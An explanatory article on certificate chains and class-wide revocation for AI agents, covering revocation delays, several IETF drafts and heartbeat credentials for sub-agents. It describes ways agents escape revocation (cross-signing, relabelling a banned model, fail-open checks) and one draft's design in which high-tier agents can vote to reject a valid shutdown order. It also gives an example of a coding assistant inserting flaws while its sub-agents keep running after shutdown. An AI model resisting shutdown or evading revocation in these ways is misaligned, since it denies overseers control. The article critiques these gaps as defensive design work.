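# Hierarchical credentials for AI agents: revoking every agent of one model, developer or platform at once

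## How a chain of credentials works and how one revocation disables everything below it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take actions, such as querying a database, buying a ticket or deploying software. The websites, banks and other agents that receive its requests need to know who sent them and what the sender is allowed to do. The agent presents a credential, such as a password, token, certificate or signed request. A hierarchical credential also shows who vouches for the agent. An issuer representing the agent's developer, its model version or the platform it runs on signs the credential, and a higher issuer vouches for that issuer.

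The appeal of this arrangement is its speed in an emergency. If a model turns out to have a dangerous fault, thousands of firms may be running agents on it, and probably nobody has a complete list of those agents. Withdrawing trust in one issuer, known as class-wide revocation, would stop every agent beneath it without anyone having to find them first. It would also cause collateral shutdown, in which agents that did nothing wrong stop too, because they share an issuer with those that did. The certificate format behind the technique dates from 1988, and browsers use it whenever they open a secure website, so most of the evidence on how the technique works in practice comes from the web.

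### Keys, certificates and chains

A chain of credentials relies on key pairs. Each pair consists of two linked numbers: a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message, but cannot use that key to sign a different message.

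A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, since the key alone doesn't identify its owner. It also contains a serial number, the issuer's name, and a start and end date. Certificates are public, but a thief can't impersonate an agent just by copying its certificate. The relying party (whoever checks the credential) can ask the agent to sign a fresh random message, which only the holder of the matching private key can do.

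The relying party still needs the issuer's public key to check the issuer's signature, and it cannot store every issuer's key. *RFC 5280*, the internet standard for certificates (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), gives this as the reason for chains. Software starts with a few public keys that it trusts directly and uses chains of certificates to verify the others. The issuer at the top, called the root, certifies intermediate issuers, which sign the certificates at the bottom. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority (an organization that signs certificates for others), keeps its root keys offline and uses four intermediates for daily signing. If a thief steals an intermediate's key, the authority can replace that intermediate without asking every browser maker to install a new root.

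In a chain for AI agents the bottom certificate belongs to one running agent. A relying party works along the chain and applies the same checks at each link:

- The public key in the upper certificate confirms the signature on the lower one.
- The issuer's name in the lower certificate matches the holder's name in the upper one.
- Today's date falls between the start and end dates.
- The upper certificate carries a mark that allows its holder to sign other certificates.
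- The lower certificate's serial number is absent from the upper issuer's record of revoked certificates.

The chain must end at a root in the relying party's trusted set. One failed check anywhere is enough to reject that path.

### One revocation, three failures

In this example, a root has certified two intermediate issuers, Alder and Birch. Alder has signed certificates for agents A1, A2 and A3, and Birch for B1, B2 and B3. A bank trusts the root and accepts all six agents. Then the root's operator revokes Alder by adding the serial number of Alder's certificate to the root's revocation list. The next time the agents connect, the bank's checks give the following results:

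| Check | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent signs the bank's random message | Pass | Pass |
| Intermediate's signature on the agent certificate | Pass | Pass |
| Agent certificate in date | Pass | Pass |
| Agent certificate absent from the intermediate's list | Pass | Pass |
| Root's signature on the intermediate's certificate | Pass | Pass |
| Intermediate's certificate in date | Pass | Pass |
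| Intermediate's certificate absent from the root's list | Fail | Pass |
| Root in the bank's trusted set | Pass | Pass |
| Outcome | Rejected | Accepted |

A1's own certificate still has a valid signature, and its serial number is on no revocation list. The bank rejects it because it can no longer link the certificate to anything it trusts. One entry has stopped three agents, and the same entry would have stopped three million. This works only if the bank checks the status of the intermediate as well as that of the agent. A bank that checked only Alder's list would miss the revocation.

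The Chrome Root Program decides which root certificates Chrome accepts. Its February 2026 statement, *Moving Forward, Together*, describes long-lived intermediate certificates as potential "single points of failure". Replacing one in a hurry could mean revoking tens or hundreds of millions of certificates.

### Why the three agents may survive

Now suppose a second root, which the bank also trusts, has also signed a certificate for Alder, which is called cross-signing. Alder has one name and one key pair but two certificates, each with its own issuer and serial number. Agent A1 can present the path through the second root. Alder's signature on A1's certificate still verifies because Alder's key is the same, and the second root's revocation list has no entry for Alder. The other two agents can do the same, so all three pass. Let's Encrypt says an authority is best thought of as "a key and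 a name", which several certificates may represent. Revoking one of those certificates leaves the others valid. To disable the class, somebody has to revoke every certificate for Alder's key, or the relying parties have to block the key itself.

In May 2026, Let's Encrypt had to revoke and reissue cross-certificates for its new roots because they lacked a required field on permitted uses, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. In the thread *Today (re)issued Certificates from Issuer YR2 have a Revoked Cert in Chain*, a website administrator named Frank reported finding a revoked certificate above his newly renewed ones. A test of a similar site, posted in reply, found two paths, one trusted and one through the old, revoked certificate. Ordinary visitors noticed no fault as long as the server sent the replacement certificate. Frank's server had not sent it, probably because his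 renewal software had dropped it.

Survival was the aim in that case because the fault lay in the paperwork, not the keys. That case also suggests how to repair a mistaken revocation. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that an issuer must not restore a certificate by deleting its entry from the revocation list. But the root can sign a new certificate for Alder's existing key, and A1, A2 and A3 work again once they present it. If a thief has Alder's private key, the root cannot safely do this, and all three agents need new certificates signed with a new key.

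### How relying parties learn of a revocation

A revocation has no effect until the relying party learns of it. The oldest way to announce revocations is the certificate revocation list, a dated file of serial numbers that is signed so that it can be distributed through untrusted servers. Each list also gives the date of the next one, and a relying party may keep using its copy until then. In a Let's Encrypt list that APNIC reproduced from April 2026, the two dates were nine days apart. A browser would have had to download all 1,562 entries in that list to check one certificate, and browsers mostly did not do this.

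The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a relying party check one certificate instead of fetching a whole revocation list. The relying party sends the issuer the certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. Relying parties may store the answer, for seven days in one of APNIC's examples, so it can be out of date. The issuer can also see from these requests which websites people visit. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for closing its OCSP service, and its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set the date at August 6, 2025. The industry had already voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, as Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* recounts.

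Browser makers now collect the issuers' revocation lists and push a digest to every copy of the browser. Firefox's digest covers all revocations and updates every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Chrome's goes out daily and covers about 1% of revocations, some 35,000 out of four million. Chromium's *CRLSets* describes Chrome's list as mainly a tool for emergencies. The list includes revoked intermediate certificates, which are the entries that matter for class-wide revocation. Mozilla also pushes a separate list of revoked intermediates and was still adding to it in March 2026, according to Mozilla's *CCADB entries generated 2026-03-12T17:02:14Z* (2026).

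A software maker can also remove an issuer from its trusted set without the issuer's cooperation. This is called distrust. It works on roots, which have no issuer above them to revoke their certificates, but it takes effect only on devices that receive the software update.

The remaining method is to issue certificates that expire so soon that the issuer can refuse to renew them instead of revoking them. Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates, though its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, still gives 90 days as the default. Industry rules will cut the maximum lifetime of public web certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and they already exempt the shortest-lived certificates from the requirement to revoke.

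These channels differ most when something breaks. Let's Encrypt notes that most OCSP software fails open, meaning that it accepts the certificate if no answer arrives. An attacker who controls the network can therefore block the query and keep using a revoked certificate. Failing closed, which means rejecting the certificate when no answer arrives, would prevent this, but an outage at the issuer would then cut off every site it had certified. One certificate extension tried to make the web fail closed by requiring browsers to refuse a site unless its server supplied a recent status answer, but it never gained wide browser support. Pushed lists in effect fail open too, since a browser that misses an update keeps using its old copy. A relying party that downloads lists itself has to choose what to do when its copy goes out of date. Only expiry fails closed by nature, because an agent that cannot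 renew its credential stops working, whether the issuer has refused it or is offline.

### The worst-case delay

For any channel that uses lists, the longest time between the decision to revoke and the last accepted request is a sum:

worst-case delay = publication time + list refresh interval + cached or open session time

Publication time runs from the decision to revoke until the new list is available. The refresh interval counts in full because a relying party may have fetched the old list just before the new one appeared. The final term covers stored verdicts and open connections, since software usually checks a certificate only when a connection begins.

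If every relying party fetches the revocation list every 60 seconds, far more often than the hourly, daily or weekly lists that Cooper and colleagues had in mind, a revocation takes effect within 60 seconds, provided that publication is instant and no sessions are open. If publication takes five seconds and the bank lets a connection run for ten minutes without a new check, the delay can reach 5 + 60 + 600 = 665 seconds, or about eleven minutes. The session accounts for 600 of those seconds, so publishing or fetching the list faster would barely help.

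If relying parties check only whether a certificate has expired, revocation takes effect after a delay equal to the certificate's remaining lifetime. For a one-hour certificate, the delay is at most 60 minutes, provided the bank closes the connection when the certificate expires. Agents that renew at the last minute have 30 minutes left on average. Agents that renew at the halfway point, a sensible precaution against outages, have between 30 and 60 minutes left, and 45 on average.

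The one-hour figure assumes that the intermediate issuer cooperates. If Alder is dishonest or a thief controls it, it can keep signing new one-hour certificates until its own certificate expires. That can be a long time on the web, where the intermediates that Let's Encrypt actively uses run until September 2028. Short-lived agent certificates are therefore a weak defence against a bad issuer unless the issuer's certificate is also short-lived or is backed by a revocation list. The formula for lists assumes that each refresh succeeds. Where software fails open, an attacker who blocks the refresh can extend the delay until a certificate in the chain expires.

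### What agents carry in 2026

Few agents have anything like the chain above. The best figures come from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The researchers took candidate servers from search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 that were live.

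| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the top row overstates how much of value is unprotected. The data do not include servers inside company networks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers (about 92%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study.

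An API key is a secret string that a service gives to a customer. Anyone who obtains the key can use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a key does not prove identity. The service can cancel the key but cannot tell from it which model is behind a request. In OAuth, a user approves an agent's access and an authorization server issues the agent a token, often limited in time and scope. That server can refuse every token belonging to one registered client program, which is a modest form of class-wide revocation. But 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers let clients register themselves automatically, so a banned client can presumably register again under a new name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that such open registration produces anonymous clients with no link to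 an accountable developer.

Workload certificates come closest to the chain in the example. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, a company's own infrastructure can give each agent a short-lived certificate and renew it automatically. South notes that this works where one organization controls the machines but doesn't extend naturally to outsiders, so a bank would have no reason to trust another company's root. The public web hierarchy can't be used instead, because an agent that calls a website is a client. Chrome's rules now limit that hierarchy to certificates that identify servers, as ZeroSSL, another certificate authority, told its customers.

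Companies appear to be improvising how they identify agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 52% of organizations represented agents by an application or workload identity, and 43% by a shared or generic service account. Disabling a shared account cuts off every agent that uses it, though nobody grouped those agents with revocation in mind. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

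### Four ways to group the same agents

A chain of certificates can disable only the classes that its issuers stand for, and the same agents fall into different classes depending on what they have in common. The developer is the company that made the model. The model version is one particular release of that model. The platform is the service on which the agent runs, and the operator is the person or firm that runs it for some purpose. Suppose that Alder and Birch are platforms, and that the six agents divide up like this:

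| Agent | Platform | Developer | Model version | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alder | Xenon | Xenon 1 | Travel agency |
| A2 | Alder | Xenon | Xenon 2 | Insurer |
| A3 | Alder | Yarrow | Yarrow 1 | Travel agency |
| B1 | Birch | Xenon | Xenon 2 | Travel agency |
| B2 | Birch | Xenon | Xenon 1 | Insurer |
| B3 | Birch | Yarrow | Yarrow 1 | Retailer |

If the fault is in Alder's servers, revoking Alder stops the right three agents. If the fault is in Xenon 2, revoking Alder stops A2 but also shuts down A1 and A3 unnecessarily, and it leaves B1 running. Revoking both platforms stops both faulty agents, along with four that have no fault.

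South suggests adding the model, its provider and its version to an agent's identity token. A bank could then refuse everything marked Xenon 2, whichever platform had issued the credential. That would be distrust, which each relying party has to apply for itself, and it works only if the platform is honest about which model is running. Designers of certificate hierarchies for agents can instead give each model version its own intermediate issuer, but they have to arrange the levels of the tree in a single order. If developers sit at the top and platforms below them, Alder needs one certificate under Xenon and another under Yarrow. One revocation can then stop all of Xenon's agents, but stopping all of Alder's takes two.

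## Proposed certificate hierarchies for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, defined roughly as one user's chat session. The ID contains an identifier unique to that instance and a set of attributes, which are any facts that could help someone decide how to deal with it. The paper compares this to aviation, where a number identifies one particular Boeing 747 but the records attached to it may also describe other 747s. Similarly, a record of past incidents attached to an AI instance's ID might cover that instance, one user, a single release such as the April 9, 2024 version of GPT-4, or every version of GPT-4.

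These attributes are enough to describe a class of agents, but not to disable it. A bank could read the release date in an ID and turn away every instance of that release, but other banks would each have to do the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever writes an ID could sign it, perhaps with a trusted third party confirming who owns the signing key. That would start a chain in which the third party could invalidate every ID from a signer by withdrawing its confirmation.

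They recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit instances without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate. Under that policy, an agent whose ID had been revoked could still get in by not showing it. Revoking a whole class of agents works only if services refuse agents without credentials, but about two in five of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 required no credential.

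### Five drafts without an issuer for models

By 2026 several people had written detailed certificate designs for agents. Five of these are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. The five are *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026), *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) and *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026).

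All five proposals are individual submissions, and the IETF has endorsed none of them. Its page for the April version of Sharif's APKI lists no publication stream or intended status, although the author labeled the draft "Standards Track" in its heading. AIGA expired on July 30, 2026.

The drafts differ in who signs the agent certificates, and therefore in which agents stop when that signer loses its standing:

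| Draft | Who signs agent certificates | Agents that stop if relying parties reject the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif's APKI | The organization that runs the agents | That organization's agents |
| Sharif's identity profile | Any certificate authority | The agents of all that authority's customers |
| Hood's AGTP-CERT | The platform that keeps a register of agents | Every agent that platform has certified |
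| Trujillo's A2A trust | The organization's registry of approved agents | That organization's agents |
| Aylward's AIGA | A regional authority | Every agent certified in that region |

None of the five designs has an issuer that represents a model version, so none can revoke every agent that uses a dangerously faulty model by revoking one issuer. Such a fault is probably the best reason to want class-wide revocation.

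### APKI: an issuer for each organization

APKI is the closest of the five to the chain in the Alder and Birch example. Its root key stays on a machine with no network connection, and the root certificate lasts 10 to 20 years. The root certifies intermediate issuers for one to five years, and each organization that operates agents has at least one. These issuers run online and sign agent certificates automatically. An agent certificate lasts an hour by default, but can last from five minutes to 24 hours.

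Revoking an organization's issuer stops the agents beneath it, whatever models they use and wherever they run. If an organization had three issuers, stopping all its agents would take three revocations. An organization could give each model its own issuer, which would let it stop all its agents that use one model, but APKI does not require this.

Sharif requires an organization's issuer to refresh its revocation list at least every 60 seconds, and the root to be able to revoke any intermediate within 60 seconds. The root's deadline is hard to meet while keeping its key offline, because someone would have to reach the machine, sign a new list and carry it to a networked computer within a minute. One solution is a second key, kept online, that can sign revocation lists for the root but cannot sign certificates. The internet certificate standard allows such a key, but Sharif does not specify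 one. The key would also attract thieves, since anyone who stole it could shut down every organization in the hierarchy.

If the root met its target and relying parties fetched its list every minute, the worst-case delay would be 60 + 60 = 120 seconds plus the length of any open session.

Revocation by the root can also fail because of how organizations learn to trust each other. Each organization publishes a trust bundle, a file of the issuer certificates from which others should start their checks, at a fixed address on its website. Others are supposed to refresh their copies at least daily. If the bundle lists the organization's own intermediate certificate as a starting point, a relying party's check stops there and never reaches the root's revocation list. The root could then revoke a dishonest organization while its partners kept accepting its agents. To reject those agents, each partner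 would have to stop trusting the organization's bundle.

#### Why one revocation cannot remove a model

APKI records the model only as a field in the agent certificate. The field gives the model's family and version, such as "claude / opus-4-6" in the draft's sample certificate. Issuers must mark the field as non-critical, so software that does not recognize it may ignore it.

If Xenon 2 developed a dangerous fault while 40 organizations were each running 500 agents on it, the agents' issuers would have to revoke all 20,000 certificates, or stop renewing them and wait up to an hour for the default certificates to expire. Computers could do this easily, but all 40 organizations would have to agree to it, and some may depend on those agents. APKI's public logs could at least help investigators find the agents, because issuers have to record every certificate there.

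Sharif excludes faults in the underlying model from APKI's scope, explaining that APKI provides identity and trust rather than model safety. This limit is reasonable for an identity standard, but it means APKI was designed for stolen keys and dishonest operators, and any help it gives with faulty models is incidental.

The model field is also only as reliable as the check behind it. An APKI certificate can name one of four attestation methods, which offer increasing assurance:

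- **Self-declared:** nobody has checked the claim.
- **CA-verified:** the certificate authority that issued the certificate tested the agent.
- **Third-party:** an independent auditor did the checking.
- **Hardware-bound:** a protected area of the processor enforces what the agent declares.

These methods mainly cover the agent's declared capabilities, but Sharif applies the same scale to claims about models. Sharif warns that an operator could claim to use an approved model, such as Claude, while using an unapproved or modified one. Self-declared claims are "trivially falsifiable", so relying parties that need high assurance must require CA verification or better. For finance and healthcare, Sharif recommends an independent auditor.

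CA verification may add little, however, because in APKI the certificate authority belongs to the organization that runs the agent. In the draft's sample certificate, the company CyberSecAI operates the agent, signs its certificate and vouches for the test. If relying parties banned Xenon 2, an operator could keep using it by having its own CA sign a certificate that names a different model. An auditor or hardware proof of which model is running would make this harder.

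### Certificates from any authority, with a kill switch

Sharif's identity profile is a more general format that any certificate authority can use. Its sample certificate, issued by the Korean certificate authority CrossCert, belongs to a Samsung procurement agent on a platform called AgentPass. Revoking CrossCert's issuing certificate would stop that agent and the agents of CrossCert's other customers, who may have nothing in common except their certificate authority. The certificate records the platform only as text, so software that compares text exactly would treat "AgentPass v1.0" and "AgentPass 1.0" as two platforms.

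The certificate can also contain the address of a kill switch. An authorized person sends that address a signed request with the serial number of one certificate, and the platform must halt the agent immediately. The agent can resume only with a new certificate.

Each request stops one agent, and Sharif's profile has no deliberate way to disable all of a platform's agents together. But it requires the platform to treat an agent as revoked if the agent's kill-switch address is unreachable. Agents on the same platform would probably share an address, so an outage there could stop all of them.

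### AGTP-CERT and A2A trust: one agent at a time

In Hood's AGTP-CERT proposal, a governance platform registers agents, records who owns them and what they may do, and signs their certificates. Hood also invites existing web certificate authorities to issue them. Each certificate lists the agent's owner and permissions but has no field for its model.

Hood's main contribution to revocation is a faster way to end open sessions. When a platform revokes an agent's certificate, it broadcasts a message to every component with an open session for that agent, and each must end the session before handling another request. The target is to end every session within 30 seconds of revocation. In the earlier example of an eleven-minute delay, an open session accounted for ten minutes, and this broadcast would remove nearly all of those ten minutes. Hood notes that pending patents may cover the mechanism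 and offers a royalty-free license.

Each broadcast names one agent and one certificate, so broadcasts do not help much with revoking a large class of agents. Hood describes only one class-wide event, the theft of a signing key, after which the platform has to revoke every certificate the key signed and issue replacements. Certificates can last 90 days, so the platform cannot wait for them to expire. Every agent certified with that key would stop until it received a replacement, even though the fault lay with the platform.

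Trujillo's design, A2A trust, is for agents that create and call other agents. An organization keeps a registry of approved agent templates, and the registry's certificate authority signs all the agent certificates. Trujillo specifies that each template defines exactly one agent, so an organization that wants many similar agents has to register a separate template for each.

Revoking one agent's certificate therefore does not stop similar agents. The registry is the root of trust and has no intermediate issuers beneath it, so the next broader option is to stop trusting the registry, which cuts off all of the organization's agents. Relying parties cannot group the agents by model either. The part of the certificate that describes the agent has nine fields, none of them for the model, and a relying party must reject a certificate that adds another field. The design does limit how long a bad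 agent can use a certificate, since certificates expire within seven days and preferably within one.

### AIGA: a fleet-wide shutdown that agents can reject

AIGA is the only one of the five drafts with an explicit command to shut down a whole fleet. Regional authorities certify agents under an offline root and assign each to one of five risk tiers, from T0 for chatbots and filters to T4 for restricted systems. An authority can order, for example, every T2 agent in a North American region to stop. To prevent misuse, the order needs signatures from more than one region.

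Aylward's classes are defined by risk and region, so they are poorly suited to stopping a faulty model. The T2 tier, for example, includes both trading bots and vehicles. An order to stop a dangerous trading model in one region could also stop vehicles there, while the same model kept trading elsewhere.

A shutdown order also differs from a revocation because it goes to the agents rather than to relying parties. A control program that the agent cannot modify runs alongside each agent and carries out the order. The agent cannot restart until an authority issues a signed token.

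In the two highest tiers, agents can reject an order. If their internal policy classes a validly signed order as anomalous, they vote on it. Aylward's example is an order to shut down a hospital. If more than about 75% of the agents vote against the order, the fleet ignores it, enters a restricted mode that permits only pre-approved safe operations, and alerts a board of human reviewers. This is meant to protect the fleet if someone hacks an authority or legally compels it to act.

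This gives a veto to the agents that people may most need to stop, since the two tiers cover artificial general intelligence and weaponized systems. A vote also corrects mistakes only if the voters make them independently. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound order. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than 75 will reject it is practically zero. If they run the same model and a shared fault causes the error, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be close to 10%.

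Aylward defends against collusion by having each agent sign its vote with a key stored in protected hardware. This stops an intruder from inventing voters, but it doesn't protect against real agents that share the same fault.

The veto is limited, because the fleet still ends up restricted and humans learn of the dispute. For a hospital, this could well be safer than an immediate stop. But the agents make the first decision, although one of AIGA's stated principles is that critical decisions remain with humans. Requiring signatures from several regions already gives some protection against one compromised authority. A hospital could also give a named person the power to delay an order for a fixed time, which would deal with Aylward's example without a vote. Revoking certificates avoids the problem, because a relying party can reject an agent without the agent's consent.

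### Ratify's refusal to build a global revoke

Ratify is a protocol in which a person or company signs certificates that delegate authority to agents. Its designers deliberately left out a command to revoke every certificate from one issuer. Ratify's documentation page *Revocation* calls such a command "operationally dangerous" because one mistake could stop 10,000 customer agents. An issuer that wants to revoke all its certificates has to identify and revoke each one individually.

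The concern is justified, but the rule offers less protection than it appears to. An issuer publishes its revocations in one signed file, and a program can put 10,000 entries in that file as easily as one, so a faulty database query could do the same damage as a mistaken command. Revoking an agent's certificate in Ratify also invalidates everything that agent has delegated to others, which is another form of class-wide revocation. If a company delegates authority to one coordinating agent, which delegates it to 10,000 more, revoking the coordinating agent's certificate stops all of them.

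Revoking certificates individually also fails if a thief copies the issuer's key. The thief can sign new certificates that are not in the issuer's records, so the issuer cannot list them as revoked, and relying parties have to reject every certificate signed with that key.

The rule does make an operator assemble the list, so the operator may notice that it contains 10,000 agents. Other designs could provide a similar safeguard by showing how many agents a revocation would stop or requiring a second person's approval. Both would still let an organization revoke an issuer in an emergency.

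### The ordering problem

Giving each model its own issuer would raise the problem of how to order the levels of the tree. On a related question, NIST asked the public in February 2026 whether to tie agents' identities to hardware, software or organizational boundaries. In October, it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), part of a series on agent identity, authentication and authorization.

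NIST's project might not settle the question for agents that deal with unknown parties. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may. A bank faces this situation when other companies' agents send it requests.

Suppose there are two models and five platforms, and every platform offers both models. With models on top, the root certifies two model issuers, each of which certifies five platform issuers. As with Xenon and Alder, removing a model takes one revocation and removing a platform takes two. With platforms on top, the root certifies five platform issuers, each of which certifies two model issuers. Removing a platform then takes one revocation, but removing a model takes five.

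In general, the number of revocations needed to remove one member of a level is the product of the sizes of all the levels above it. This table adds 20 operators and assumes that every combination exists:

| Order, from top to bottom | To remove a model | To remove a platform | To remove an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, platform, operator | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Platform, model, operator | 5 | 1 | 10 |
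| Operator, platform, model | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Getting the issuers to act is harder than processing the revocations, since even 100 revocations are little work for a computer. When platforms sit directly below the root, each platform certifies its own model issuers and must revoke them itself. Removing a model therefore requires five companies to cooperate and is complete only when the slowest has acted. If one refuses, the root can only revoke that whole platform, which also stops its agents that run the other model.

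Putting models at the top of the hierarchy gives developers this power instead. A platform needs a certificate from each developer whose models it uses, and any of those developers can cut it off from their own models. The best order depends on which emergency is more urgent and whom people trust to respond. A faulty model and a hacked platform could each need a response within minutes, so no single order suits both.

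### Three ways around the ordering problem

An agent could carry one certificate for its model and another for its platform, and a bank would require both to be valid. For agent A2, the developer's issuer would certify that the holder of A2's key runs Xenon 2, and Alder would certify that the holder of the same key runs on Alder. Removing any model or platform would take one revocation. The system would need seven issuers below the root, compared with 12 in the tree with models on top and 15 in the tree with platforms on top.

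Both certificates must contain the same public key. Otherwise, an agent running a banned model could present a model certificate that belongs to another agent. The relying party must also require both certificates. If either one is enough, an agent can still be accepted after one is revoked by presenting the other, much as Alder's agents were still accepted through a second root. Trujillo has a comparable rule for templates, which need signatures from the owner and from a separate policy authority. The owner and the authority must use different keys, and relying parties must reject a template if either signature fails.

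The drawbacks are mostly operational. An agent that renews a one-hour certificate at the halfway point makes 48 renewals a day, and a second certificate raises that to 96. An outage at either issuer can stop the agent. The developer also needs a way to confirm which model is running on another company's servers. The renewals would show the developer how many agents use the model there, which some platforms may not want to share.

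**Deny rules on certificate fields.** Relying parties could refuse Xenon 2 agents by reading a model field in their certificates, as South suggested for identity tokens. This needs no new issuers. Deny rules are also the most precise of the three remedies because they can combine several fields. If the fault appears only when Xenon 2 runs on Alder, the bank can block just that combination. Hood describes gateways that read the permissions in an agent's certificate when a session opens and check every request against them. A gateway could check a model field in a similar way.

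But a thousand banks and shops would each have to decide separately whether to block a class of agents, unless they subscribed to a shared set of rules, as browsers do for revoked web certificates. The publisher of those rules could then disable a whole class of agents, deliberately or by mistake.

Deny rules also work only if the field is present, accurate and consistently spelled. Under APKI, an operator that self-declares its model claims could get around a ban on Xenon 2 by writing "Xenon 1" in its next certificates. If certificates last one hour and agents renew them halfway through, the whole fleet could have new labels within about half an hour.

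An agent's certificate could point to one revocation list for its model and another for its platform. The developer would maintain the model's list, and the platform would maintain its own. One entry on either list would disable every agent of that model or platform, and each agent would still need only one certificate. The issuer's signature has to cover these pointers so that an agent cannot remove them.

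Relying parties would have more to download. If each of the two models and five platforms had its own list, a relying party that fetched all seven every 60 seconds would make 7 × 1,440 = 10,080 downloads a day, regardless of the number of agents. Adding lists for 20 operators would raise the total to 38,880. A bank could manage that, but a small website might find it a nuisance.

Outages are a more serious problem. For services that receive requests from software, Ratify recommends refreshing lists every 60 seconds and, if that fails, using the old copy until it is 300 seconds old. After that, the service rejects the agent. If relying parties applied those settings to model lists, they could end up rejecting every agent that runs a developer's model whenever the developer's list went offline for more than five minutes. Accepting older copies would reduce that danger, but relying parties would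 then keep accepting newly revoked agents for longer during an outage.

Status lists are probably the easiest remedy to add to a design such as APKI, because they need only an extra field and let the developer stop a faulty model without each platform's agreement. However, the issuer chooses which model list the certificate names, so a dishonest issuer can name the wrong one. Separate certificates protect better against this, since a platform that wanted to mislabel a model would also have to deceive the developer.

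## Heartbeat credentials and the problem of sub-agents

Agents also give credentials to other agents. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job, may start dozens of sub-agents and get each one a token for the tools it needs. Shutting down the orchestrator does not necessarily stop the sub-agents.

OAuth lets a server cancel derived tokens when it cancels the original, but does not require it to. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes exchanging one token for another as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the separate standard for cancelling tokens, deals with one token at a time.

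*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that sends out 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens to repair a company's software. The assistant starts adding security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, can keep deploying the bad code until their tokens expire.

One remedy is for the authorization server to cancel the sub-agents' tokens too. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a command that specifies an agent and how many levels below it to revoke. The command can also suspend an agent for a fixed time, which would make a mistake easier to reverse. But the server can only revoke sub-agents it has a record of, and the draft does not explain how the server gets information about which agent created which. Its security section reads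 "TBD", and it expired on October 29, 2026.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two other remedies. Tokens could expire after about five minutes, or each token could name its parent so that the service can check the whole chain. Longer chains take longer to check.

### How a heartbeat credential works

Deochake's protocol, HBHC, makes a sub-agent's credential depend on its parent agent still running. The parent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and relying parties refuse any sub-agent that cannot show a recent one. The operator can therefore revoke the sub-agents by stopping the parent.

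The protocol uses a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data. It works in four steps:

1. The parent computes each child's private key from a secret of its own and the child's ID. The child's credential contains a hash of that ID and the parent's public heartbeat key, which ties the child to this parent.
2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals. In each interval it hashes its public heartbeat key together with the interval's number, signs the result and sends it to its children.
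3. When a child contacts a relying party, it receives a fresh random message. The child signs that message together with the interval number and the heartbeat's signature, and returns the result with its credential.
4. The relying party checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential names this parent, and that the child signed the random message.

The relying party needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key, so it can do all this without contacting anyone.

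These checks leave two gaps. Anyone can compute the hash in step 1 from public information, so the relying party must also confirm that a trusted issuer signed the credential. Deochake's OAuth version includes that check. The published procedure also checks only one parent. If an orchestrator stops but a coordinator beneath it keeps running, the coordinator can still sign heartbeats for its workers. Revocation therefore reaches the lower levels only if the relying party checks a heartbeat from every level. Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

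### Forty seconds instead of an hour

Deochake proves a limit on how long a child can keep authenticating after its parent's revocation:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

W_z is this "zombie window", W_max is the maximum heartbeat age that relying parties accept, Δ_h is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the relying party's. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and matching clocks, the zombie window is at most 30 + 10 + 0 = 40 seconds.

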